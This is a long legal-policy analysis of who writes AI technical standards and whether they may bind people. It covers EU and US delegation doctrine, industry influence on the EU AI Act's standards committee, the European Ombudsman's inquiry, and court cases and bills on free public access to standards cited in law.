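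The Texas AI law, which ties part of a defence to the "most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile, is probably less vulnerable to a delegation challenge than Pennsylvania's old statute was. Texas courts review delegations to private bodies more strictly than delegations to public ones, and NIST is a federal agency. The profile is also only one way to qualify for the defence. NIST still does not answer to Texas voters, but a court could avoid that problem by reading the clause to mean the version that existed when the law passed.

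Illinois requires auditors of frontier developers to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". The law doesn't name a standards body, so no single body can rewrite that duty. The risk instead is that an auditor could object that the phrase is too vague to follow, although a court might well treat it as an ordinary requirement to use professional care.

### The Meroni limits in the EU

The EU's main rule on delegation also comes from a case about heavy industry. In the 1950s the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, let two private bodies in Brussels run a scheme that subsidised imported scrap metal. The two bodies worked out how much each steel company had to pay. An Italian company, Meroni, challenged its bill and won in 1958.

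In *Meroni v High Authority*, the Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers, and must be able to check their use against objective criteria. It may not delegate discretion wide enough to make policy. It also cannot avoid duties, such as giving reasons for its decisions, by delegating the work.

The Court relaxed these limits somewhat in 2014, when it let the EU's financial markets authority restrict short selling in emergencies. The legislation set precise conditions, and courts could review what the authority did. But unlike CEN and CENELEC, the authority is a public body with a duty to act in the EU's interest.

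Defenders of harmonised standards answer that the EU has not delegated any lawmaking power, because companies may comply in other ways and a standard has no legal effect until the European Commission cites it. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it plays a "central role" before, during and after drafting. After *James Elliott*, it revised its template for requesting standards, gave its officials guidance on checking them, and moved the citations from the notices section of the Official Journal to the legislation section.

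This is a good answer where the law is specific. If an EU act required brakes to stop a lorry within a set distance, the Commission could easily tell whether a standard achieved that. The answer is much less convincing where the law requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable", as Article 9 of the AI Act does. A strict limit and a lenient one might both count as acceptable. The Commission says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows the proper procedure and meets the legal requirements, so the committee could end up choosing between the two limits.

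The horse racing authority had a similar freedom, and the Fifth Circuit thought it was too broad. The comparison isn't exact, because racehorse owners had to obey the authority's rules, whereas a provider of hiring tools can ignore a harmonised standard. But *Carter Coal* suggests that a right to stay out counts for less when staying out is expensive.

### Why AI sharpens the objection

Suppose a committee decides that a hiring tool may shortlist women at a rate four percentage points below the rate for men. If a tool shortlists 30 percent of men, it may shortlist 260 of every 1,000 women who apply instead of 300. Engineers can say how to measure the gap and how much it would cost a company to reduce it, but they have no special knowledge of whether shortlisting 40 fewer women is acceptable.

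Even choosing how to measure fairness involves a value judgment. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that a scoring system cannot satisfy several common definitions of fairness at once unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same underlying rate of the predicted outcome. A committee writing a fairness standard therefore usually has to decide which definition to give up.

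Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius made the best-known critique in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). They argued that standards bodies would do much of the real rulemaking, even though these bodies had little experience of fundamental rights and gave consumer and civil society groups little influence. They also pointed out that the European Parliament could not veto a harmonised standard. Parliament still has no veto, but it may file a formal objection.

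Safety standards have arguably always involved political choices, since a committee that sets the strength of a stair rail also accepts that some people will fall. Fairness standards differ partly in degree, but also because a committee can use accident records to find out whether a rail is too weak, and has no records that would settle which definition of fairness is right. Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, academics cited in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), observe that the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights.

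EU case law gives the objection some support. In 2012 the Court of Justice annulled rules on patrolling sea borders that the Council, which represents national governments, had adopted without the Parliament's full involvement. The rules gave border guards powers that could seriously interfere with people's rights, and the Court held that such choices belonged to the EU legislature. If the Council could not make them this way, a private committee would seem to have even less authority to make them. However, a standard gives nobody power over job applicants, and discrimination law protects them whatever the standard contains.

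*Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), by Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, considers how standards committees should handle these hard questions. A committee could answer them itself, but it has no democratic mandate to do so. It could adopt whatever people already agree on, but where they agree on little, developers would end up deciding. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt prefer standards that require companies to run minimum tests and publish the results, so that people closer to each use can judge them.

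The EU's draft standard on risk management is close to the outcome they feared, since it lets Alder, the invented provider of a hiring tool, choose its own acceptable gap. The committee has avoided a political decision and left it to a company with a financial interest in the answer. If Alder also had to publish the gap, employers and applicants could at least object to it.

### The case for private drafters

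*Taking Standards Seriously*, an article on AI governance from the International Center for Law & Economics, defends private standards as the best available option when ideal regulation is out of reach. It argues that open committees have more technical expertise than regulators, adapt faster and produce rules that work across borders. It accepts that industry may capture the process, but considers that good institutional design and government support can manage this risk.

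The argument about expertise is strong because few governments employ enough people who know how to test an AI system for hidden weaknesses. The argument about speed has looked weaker in the EU, where the AI Act's standards are badly late. The article lists as a drawback that standards are not binding, but the constitutional objection arises only once a law makes them binding.

Using international standards can also leave some European groups with less say. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, more than a third of the standards that JTC 21, the European committee on AI, was developing in 2024 closely resembled ISO/IEC texts. This helps companies that sell in many countries. But the trade unions and consumer groups that the EU pays to take part in European committees have no automatic right to join the international ones, which may have made many of the choices before a text reaches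 Europe.

### Who writes the AI Act's standards

Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 people who appeared to be involved in JTC 21. Of these, 54 came from companies and 24 from consultancies, together 55 percent of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks (16 percent) and 13 from civil society (9 percent). More than half of the company representatives worked for European companies, but only a few multinationals had several people each, including Microsoft and IBM with four current employees apiece.

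No official list of members with their employers exists, so the researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added some they found through other people's mentions or conference profiles. They could not confirm every membership. The Commission had told them that more than 200 experts took part, so their count missed at least 57 people. They saw no reason to think these omissions biased the results, but consultants who sell advice on standards surely have more reason to advertise their membership than civil servants do.

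If the committee had exactly 200 experts, including all 143, then companies and consultancies made up 39 to 68 percent of it and civil society made up 7 to 35 percent, depending on the affiliations of the missing 57. The 55 percent figure is therefore a reasonable estimate for late 2024, but it is not enough to prove that industry had a majority.

The Commission's own statements don't settle whether industry holds a majority. In January 2025 it acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants". A year later it relied on the committee's questionnaire, launched in March 2025, which put industry below half. The membership may have changed, or the categories may differ. For example, the questionnaire could class a self-employed consultant as an "independent" whom the campaigners counted as part of a consultancy. Outsiders cannot check because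 the questionnaire results are on a platform that requires a login.

Head counts also don't show who holds the power, because national standards bodies vote on the drafts, not individual experts. The publicly funded civil society groups have no vote. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half the seats on the French, British and Dutch committees that prepare national positions. Only 2 of the 89 British members came from civil society. A multinational with offices in several countries can join several of these committees. One anonymous expert recalled that people from seven countries who expressed similar views turned out to "have the same line manager".

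Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, though the rules require a delegation's leader to present the position its national committee has agreed on.

Some evidence supports the other side. According to the European Commission, an organisation representing small businesses leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the group on inclusiveness. The EU gives the trade unions about €366,000 a year for all their work on standards, and the consumer organisation ANEC about €1.37 million.

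Large companies have also lost at least one important argument. An expert who sat on the European and international committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that big American technology companies pushed for ISO/IEC 42001 as the AI Act's quality management standard. The committee wrote EN 18286 instead, although the dispute delayed the work by more than a year. The Commission had found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, so the outcome is also some evidence that the Commission's oversight works.

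### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about the Commission in July 2025. The Ombudsman investigates maladministration by EU institutions, so it has no authority over the private standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. The group argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and that the Commission must therefore ensure that private bodies write them openly and with a fair balance of interests. It wanted the Commission to impose rules on transparency and balance like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

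Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025. In her letter, published as *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "not only technical but also broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission (2025) had told the campaigners in writing that it was "strongly involved" in the process, but had denied responsibility for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. Anjinho found that denial hard to reconcile with *James Elliott*, in which the Court relied on the Commission's "detailed monitoring".

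In a more careful reply on 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted responsibility for monitoring the process and checking the final drafts, but not for technical content. It also said its own officials would review the AI standards, with help from the Joint Research Centre. For other standards, it had hired consultants from EY, a firm that also had people on JTC 21.

The European Commission refused to apply the rules for expert groups to the committee. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The same requirement would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider from the committee and deprive it of expertise it needs. This is a fair objection to adopting the rules in full, but it does not explain why experts with an interest could not disclose it, which was most of what the campaigners wanted.

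The Commission argued against releasing the committee's minutes and other drafting documents. It said a standard is not part of EU law until the Official Journal cites it, so the public interest that requires disclosure of a finished standard does not extend to the papers behind it. It also said that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' business. But in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Anjinho noted that the Court had not ruled on access to such documents, and asked for a meeting about what powers the Commission had to demand more openness.

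The European Ombudsman decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve more of civil society. But she stressed that procedures for writing such important measures should be transparent, and suggested ways for the Commission to encourage this. The Commission does not have to follow her suggestions.

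### Could a court still object?

The Ombudsman examined whether the Commission had administered the system properly, not whether the system is lawful. Only the EU courts can decide whether it exceeds the limits in *Meroni* or whether the legislature left too much to a private committee. Her finding would help the Commission in court as evidence of real oversight, but a challenger could quote her remark about discretionary choices, since *Meroni* forbids institutions to delegate wide discretion.

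A member state has only a little over two months to ask the EU courts to annul the Commission's decision citing a standard. For EN 18286, that period ends around the turn of the year. A company or campaign group would first have to show that the decision directly concerned it. A challenge is more likely to arise from a dispute in a national court. If an authority accepted Alder's tool because it followed a cited standard on bias, rejected applicants might argue that the citation was invalid, and the national judge could refer the question to the Court of Justice.

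EN 18286 would be a poor test case because it mostly concerns how a company organises its work. A standard that set a numerical limit on bias would raise the issue directly. The Court could hold that the choice of limit belonged to the legislature, without ruling against harmonised standards in general.

### Moving the political choices elsewhere

The Commission's proposed reform of October 2026 would address part of the problem. EUbusiness reports that it would strengthen the duty of standards bodies to involve civil society, academics, public authorities and small companies, and add requirements on transparency and accountability. Parliament and the Council have yet to examine it. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards among the problems that led to the revision.

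At a hearing of the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, Alejandro Moledo del Río of the European Disability Forum argued that the EU should stop outsourcing these standards and have an accountable body develop them (EESC, 2026). The consumer organisation ANEC would keep the present system but confine it to technical matters. *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* (CEN-CENELEC) calls for clearer requests from the Commission and a permanent Commission team to assess the results.

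Clearer requests would answer the constitutional objection most directly. If the request for a bias standard fixed the acceptable gap, or at least the definition of fairness, the committee would only have to work out how to measure it. The Commission would still be making the political choice, which Parliament might reasonably want to make itself. EESC's *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* recommends assessing each request before the Commission sends it, which would at least reveal such choices early.

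The Commission could also write the rules itself as common specifications. This would remove the problem of private delegation, but officials can also consult too narrowly. The National Board of Trade Sweden's *Common Specifications* argues that the drafting procedure needs clearer safeguards for transparency, inclusiveness and legitimacy, much the same things campaigners want from JTC 21.

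## Must a binding standard be free to read?

In the United States, a binding standard does not have to be free to read, as long as people can reasonably obtain it. In the EU, the Court of Justice has required free access both to standards that legislation makes compulsory and to harmonised standards that companies may choose to follow. In both places, a paywall does not normally excuse a company from following a compulsory standard, and the usual remedy is access to the text.

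### What AI standards cost

EN 18286, the EU's quality management standard for AI, costs €32.24 including tax from EVS (2026), the Estonian standards body, which also lets people browse it from €2.48. DIN (2026), the German body, charges at least €149.80 for the German version. CEN and CENELEC leave sales to their national members, which set their own prices. The requirements are the same in both editions, so a German company that reads English can save over €100 by buying from EVS.

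ISO/IEC 42001 costs 225 Swiss francs in IEC's online store. Companies often buy related standards with it. ISO's *AI and information security management package* combines it with a standard on information security for 342 francs, and ISO's *Responsible AI governance and impact standards package* combines it with one on assessing the impact of AI systems for 365 francs. Bought separately, the three standards would cost 561 francs. A company can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 without the other two, but it needs ISO/IEC 22989 for the terminology.

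EN 18286 also includes a comparison with ISO/IEC 42001, and BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) mentions one with ISO 9001, the general standard on quality management. A company that wants to use either comparison needs the corresponding ISO standard as well. Most of the AI Act's other standards are still drafts. If Alder, the invented provider of a hiring tool, eventually needs eight standards at the price of EN 18286, it will pay about €260 in Estonia or €1,200 in Germany, plus the cost of any new editions and extra copies for colleagues.

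The price is small compared with the cost of running a quality management system, but it is a bigger obstacle for a rejected applicant, who would have to pay before finding out whether the standard contains anything useful to her. The NIST framework does not have this problem, because NIST publishes it free online and US copyright does not protect works by federal employees.

### The argument for free access

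Peter Strauss, a law professor at Columbia University, argued for free access in *Private Standards Organizations and Public Law* (2013). One of his examples was a federal rule on workplace caution signs. An employer had to buy a standard from a private organisation to find out which colours the rule required.

Strauss starts from the principle that nobody can own the law. When an agency orders people to follow a standard, the standard becomes law, whoever wrote it. Its publisher can then charge a high price, because customers who have to comply can't switch to a competing text. The statutory phrase "reasonably available" dates from the 1960s, when readers depended on paper copies. Strauss argues that the phrase should now mean free online access to standards, since the rest of federal law is free online.

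Strauss also suggested that agencies could avoid the conflict by writing the legal requirement themselves and citing the standard as one way to meet it. The standard would remain voluntary, and its publisher could go on selling it. EU harmonised standards work roughly this way.

In *Private Control over Access to the Law* (2014), Nina Mendelson of the University of Michigan argued that the debate had focused too much on the companies that have to comply. Safety rules also exist for people who buy toys or live near pipelines, she wrote, and these people need to know what protection the law gives them before they can choose a product sensibly, report a violation or ask the agency for a stricter rule. She added that voters need the text to judge whether the agency did its job, particularly when employees of the regulated companies helped to write the standard. Mendelson also argued that charging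 people to read the law treats it as if it did not concern them.

Her argument applies well to AI. Alder can afford EN 18286, and its engineers will probably have a copy. The applicants whom the AI Act protects have less money and no professional reason to buy it.

### The argument for negotiated access

Emily Bremer, whose research led to a federal advisory agency's 2011 recommendation on incorporation by reference, agrees that people need access to the standards but would not require agencies to publish them for free. Congress told agencies to use private standards, and under government policy they must respect copyright. Many standards bodies fund their work by selling their standards. If an agency published the text for free, these bodies could lose that income, and the government might owe them compensation for taking their property.

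If binding standards were free, someone would have to replace the lost sales revenue. Higher membership fees could give large companies more influence over the drafts, while public funding would shift the cost to taxpayers. If standards bodies produced fewer standards, agencies would have to write more rules themselves. Bremer therefore wants agencies to negotiate access with each publisher, such as a free online copy that people can read but not download. Professionals would still buy working copies.

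Mendelson replies that a publisher who controls the free copy can make readers register, stop them from printing, or take the copy down. Strauss's proposal addresses the compensation problem more directly, because an agency that keeps a standard voluntary takes nothing from the publisher.

Bremer's concern about income is reasonable, but standards bodies have struggled to prove the loss in court. In a copyright case decided in Washington in 2023, over standards that a non-profit had posted for years, the publishers offered no economic analysis of harm, and ASTM's sales had grown in the meantime. However, many of the posted editions were out of date, and engineers usually want the current one. That evidence is a weaker guide to how free access would affect sales of a new AI standard, whose cited edition is also the one on sale.

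### Who may copy a standard in the United States

*An Updated Pro Codes Act* recounts *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress International* (2002), a Fifth Circuit case about a private organisation's model building code that two small Texas towns had adopted as law. Peter Veeck bought the code for $72 and posted it on a website. The court held that the code, once enacted, was law that anyone could copy. But it distinguished a code written for towns to enact from a standard that was written for other purposes and is merely cited in a law. By that reasoning, ISO/IEC 42001 would keep its copyright more easily than a model AI law that a trade association had drafted for states to pass.

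The Supreme Court decided a related question in *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020). Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit that publishes legal materials, had posted Georgia's official code with its annotations, which summarised court decisions and other sources but did not bind anyone. The Court held by five votes to four that copyright did not protect the annotations, because a legislature cannot be the author, in the copyright sense, of works it produces as part of its legislative duties. This rule depends on who wrote the text and whether they had power to make law, so it does not settle whether copyright protects a binding text that a private committee wrote.

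Lower courts have mostly avoided that question by relying on fair use, a US rule that permits some copying without the owner's permission. The Congressional Research Service reports that standards bodies have generally but not always lost recent cases on this ground. The Reporters Committee's *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc* explains that in *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), the federal appeals court in Washington held that non-commercial posting of standards incorporated into law was fair use. Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit, could therefore post the standards even though they remained under copyright.

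ASTM's newer case is against UpCodes, which runs a searchable database of building rules. UpCodes lets anyone with an account read the rules for free and charges for extras such as bookmarks and AI tools. In 2024 it began posting ten ASTM standards that the 2018 International Building Code incorporates. That code is also privately written, but Philadelphia and other places have adopted it as law, so builders there had to follow the ASTM standards it cites.

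On 7 April 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to order UpCodes to take the standards down while the lawsuit continues. U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc’y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) summarises how the court applied the four fair use factors:

- **Purpose.** ASTM publishes standards to spread good industry practice, whereas UpCodes publishes them to tell people what the law requires. This outweighed any commercial benefit to UpCodes.
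- **Type of work.** Technical standards are factual, and copyright protects them less once they are part of the law.
- **Amount copied.** UpCodes could copy whole standards because the building code incorporated all of them. That included their non-mandatory passages, which can help a reader understand the mandatory ones.
- **Effect on the market.** The copies could replace ASTM's own, but nine of the ten standards had newer editions. The court could not tell how much income ASTM stood to lose, so this factor favoured neither side.

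LawNext's *Third Circuit Rules That UpCodes Publication of Incorporated Building Standards Is Likely* (2026) notes that UpCodes had not posted newer editions of the incorporated standards. A company that posted the current edition of an AI standard before any law cited it could not rely on this ruling.

The Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol’s Transformative Use Clarifications* objects that the court confused UpCodes's stated mission with the actual purpose of its copying. The objection has some merit, since a builder may open either ASTM's version or UpCodes's to find the same test method. ASTM could still win if it proves serious loss of income. The courts do not appear to have issued a final ruling as of early December 2026.

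### What "reasonably available" has come to mean

In practice, "reasonably available" means that people can get the standard, though they may have to pay for it. Strauss and others petitioned the Office of the Federal Register in 2012 to require free online access. The Office refused in its 2014 rule and instead required agencies to explain how people can obtain each standard.

A reader can usually buy the standard or inspect a copy by appointment at a government office. Some standards are also free to read on the publisher's website or on a portal run by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). When FDA incorporated ISO 13485, it pointed readers to the ANSI portal, so the maker of an AI stroke detector can read its main quality management duties without paying. The maker has to buy ISO 14971, the risk management standard, which FDA recognises but has not incorporated, unless it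 finds a library copy.

Congress has demanded more for pipelines. It passed a statute in 2011 that prohibited the pipeline regulator from incorporating standards that were not free online. In 2013 it dropped the word "online" and allowed more time, but still required free access. The regulator then reached agreements with most of the standards bodies concerned. Bremer's negotiated approach can evidently work, though it probably works better when the agency can't cite the standard without an agreement.

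Lisa Milice, a mother, challenged the federal safety standard for infant bath seats because she would have had to pay to read it. A federal appeals court dismissed her case in 2021 because she filed it too late. No appeals court seems to have decided whether a price alone can make a federal standard unavailable.

### The Pro Codes Act

A bill in Congress would write a version of the read-only compromise into copyright law. IPWatchdog's *As ‘Pro Codes Act’ is Reintroduced, Opponents Warn of Threats to Standards* (2026) reports that four senators from both parties introduced the latest version on 19 March 2026. Under the U.S. Senate's *Pro Codes Act of 2026* (2026), a standard cited in law would keep its copyright if the publisher put all the incorporated parts online for free, with a searchable table of contents and index. The publisher would have to post them within a "reasonable period"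 of learning about the citation.

The publisher could require readers to open an account and accept its terms, but could not use their personal information without consent. The Congressional Research Service notes that the House version would not require the publisher to allow printing or downloading. Anyone who claimed that the publisher had broken these conditions would have to prove it.

The bill does not mention fair use, so UpCodes could presumably still raise that defence. But a court might find UpCodes' copying less necessary if everyone could already read the original for free.

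Standards bodies disagree about the bill. Pauley, testifying for the National Fire Protection Association, told Congress that it would protect the income that pays for standards. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers says in *SDOs, Experts Agree* (2026) that it opposes the bill because it would weaken copyright. The bill preserves copyright, but it also covers citations in local laws. If one town cited a standard, the publisher would have to post it for free or risk losing the copyright.

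*An Updated Pro Codes Act*, a note in the Columbia Law Review, supports a modified bill with stronger guarantees for readers. A House subcommittee held a hearing on 21 April 2026, but Congress does not appear to have passed the bill by early December.

### Free reading in the EU

In the EU's leading case, Public.Resource.Org and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for access to four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on a test for nickel. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Court of Justice ruled for the two groups in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024).

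The Court reasoned that harmonised standards are part of EU law, as it had held in *James Elliott*. People may need to read them to check whether a product meets legal requirements, and the rule of law requires free access to the law. The public interest in disclosure therefore overrode the commercial interests, even for the toy standards, where manufacturers could comply in other ways. The EU has gone further than Strauss, who would let publishers charge for voluntary standards.

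The Court did not decide whether copyright can protect harmonised standards. In Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies' funding* (2024), CEN and CENELEC emphasised that their copyright had survived, while lawyers for the two groups that brought the case predicted a "full reset" of the European system. So far the Commission's position has been closer to that of CEN and CENELEC.

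A person who wants a cited standard can now ask the Commission for it, log in to an EU website and read it there for free. The website blocks downloading, printing and forwarding. According to a Commission decision (European Commission, 2025), the same two groups requested 15 standards on 31 May 2024 and got links to them on 13 November, more than five months later. For one of the standards, the Commission had only a German text.

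The groups wanted files without the technical locks. The Commission answered that CEN had supplied the files locked, without the password, and that the right of access covers only documents an institution already has. It also relied on a provision that preserves copyright limits on reproducing released documents. The groups rejected its terms of use as unlawful conditions.

Reading online is enough for checking one clause, but it is much less useful for a researcher comparing ten standards or a campaign group that wants to show its members the exact wording. The right also starts late, because it covers cited standards but not the committee's working papers. The European Ombudsman has asked for more openness in this area.

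CEN and CENELEC (2025) accept that standards can be free to read as long as they remain under copyright. At an EESC hearing in March 2026, Guillaume Roty, a Commission official responsible for standards policy, said that, according to the Court, standards "should be public, free, and accessible". His description is broader than the Court's rulings, which cover standards with legal effects under EU law, not every private standard. Adach lists access to standards among the problems behind the Commission's October 2026 reform proposal.

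### The challenge by ISO and IEC

Many harmonised standards are ISO or IEC texts that CEN or CENELEC has adopted, so making a European standard free to read can also make an international one free. ISO and IEC sued the Commission on 6 December 2024 over its decision to release such texts. The EU General Court's *International Electrotechnical Commission and ISO v Commission* (2025) sets out their case.

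ISO and IEC argue that the 2024 judgment covered only harmonised standards, and that the Commission never assessed whether an overriding public interest justified releasing international ones. They also say the Commission took their intellectual property without fair compensation, failed to consult them, and made the texts available worldwide, including to people not subject to EU law. They add that disclosure could harm the EU's international relations, because world trade rules rely on the two organisations.

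The General Court, which hears such cases first, does not appear to have ruled on ISO and IEC's challenge by early December 2026. The Court of Justice weakened part of that challenge in its April judgment on cigarette tests, which requires free access to ISO standards that EU legislation makes compulsory. But the Court of Justice also said that the EU must bear the cost, which helps ISO and IEC argue for compensation.

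The outcome matters less for EN 18286 because CEN and CENELEC wrote it themselves. EVS lists a 2026 European edition of ISO/IEC 42001, but the Commission has not cited it under the AI Act. Neither judgment clearly gives anyone a right to read that standard for free.

### Does a paywall make a standard unenforceable?

A standard behind a paywall is usually still enforceable, and the copyright cases do not change this. When the Third Circuit let UpCodes keep ten standards online, Philadelphia's builders still had to follow them. If the court had ruled for ASTM, the builders would have had the same duties but fewer places to read the standards.

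Under US federal law, a company could argue that a standard was so expensive or hard to find that it was not "reasonably available", and that the Director of the Federal Register should not have approved it. If a court agreed, the agency could not enforce the standard against a company that had no actual notice of its contents. But a price of a few hundred dollars is unlikely to persuade a judge, because the Director has long approved standards that people must buy.

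In the EU, the answer differs for companies and members of the public. Under the cigarette judgments, a company must follow a compulsory standard that it can get from its national standards body. The 2026 requirement of free access does not clearly release a company from that duty if it could have bought a copy. A member of the public may not be bound until she has had access to the official text, which she can demand for free.

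The question does not arise for a voluntary standard such as EN 18286, which no provider has a duty to follow.

### A small developer and an injured patient

Suppose Birch, Alder's smaller competitor, is deciding whether to follow EN 18286. It can ask the Commission for read-only access and check whether the standard suits a company its size. If it goes ahead, it will probably buy a copy, because employees can't easily build procedures from a text they aren't allowed to print or download. At the Estonian price, the copy will be one of the cheapest parts of adopting the standard.

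Birch has no similar right if a customer's contract requires ISO/IEC 42001. It would have to pay for the text or find a library copy. If Birch sold a stroke detector in the United States, it could read ISO 13485 for free on ANSI's portal, but it would have to follow the standard even if the text were not free.

Suppose the stroke detector misses a patient's stroke. If the patient is American, her lawyer can use the same portal to read clause 7.1 of ISO 13485 and learn what risk records the manufacturer should have kept. If she lives in Lyon, her lawyer can ask the Commission for any harmonised standard that covers the product, though a five-month wait would be a problem with a court deadline approaching. In both cases the lawyer can also buy the standard, which costs far less than an expert witness.

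Free access matters more before the patient has a lawyer, when she is trying to work out whether anyone did anything wrong. She can learn from the standard which tests and records to ask about, but the results are in the manufacturer's files. She has no general right to read those files for free and may need a court order to see them.
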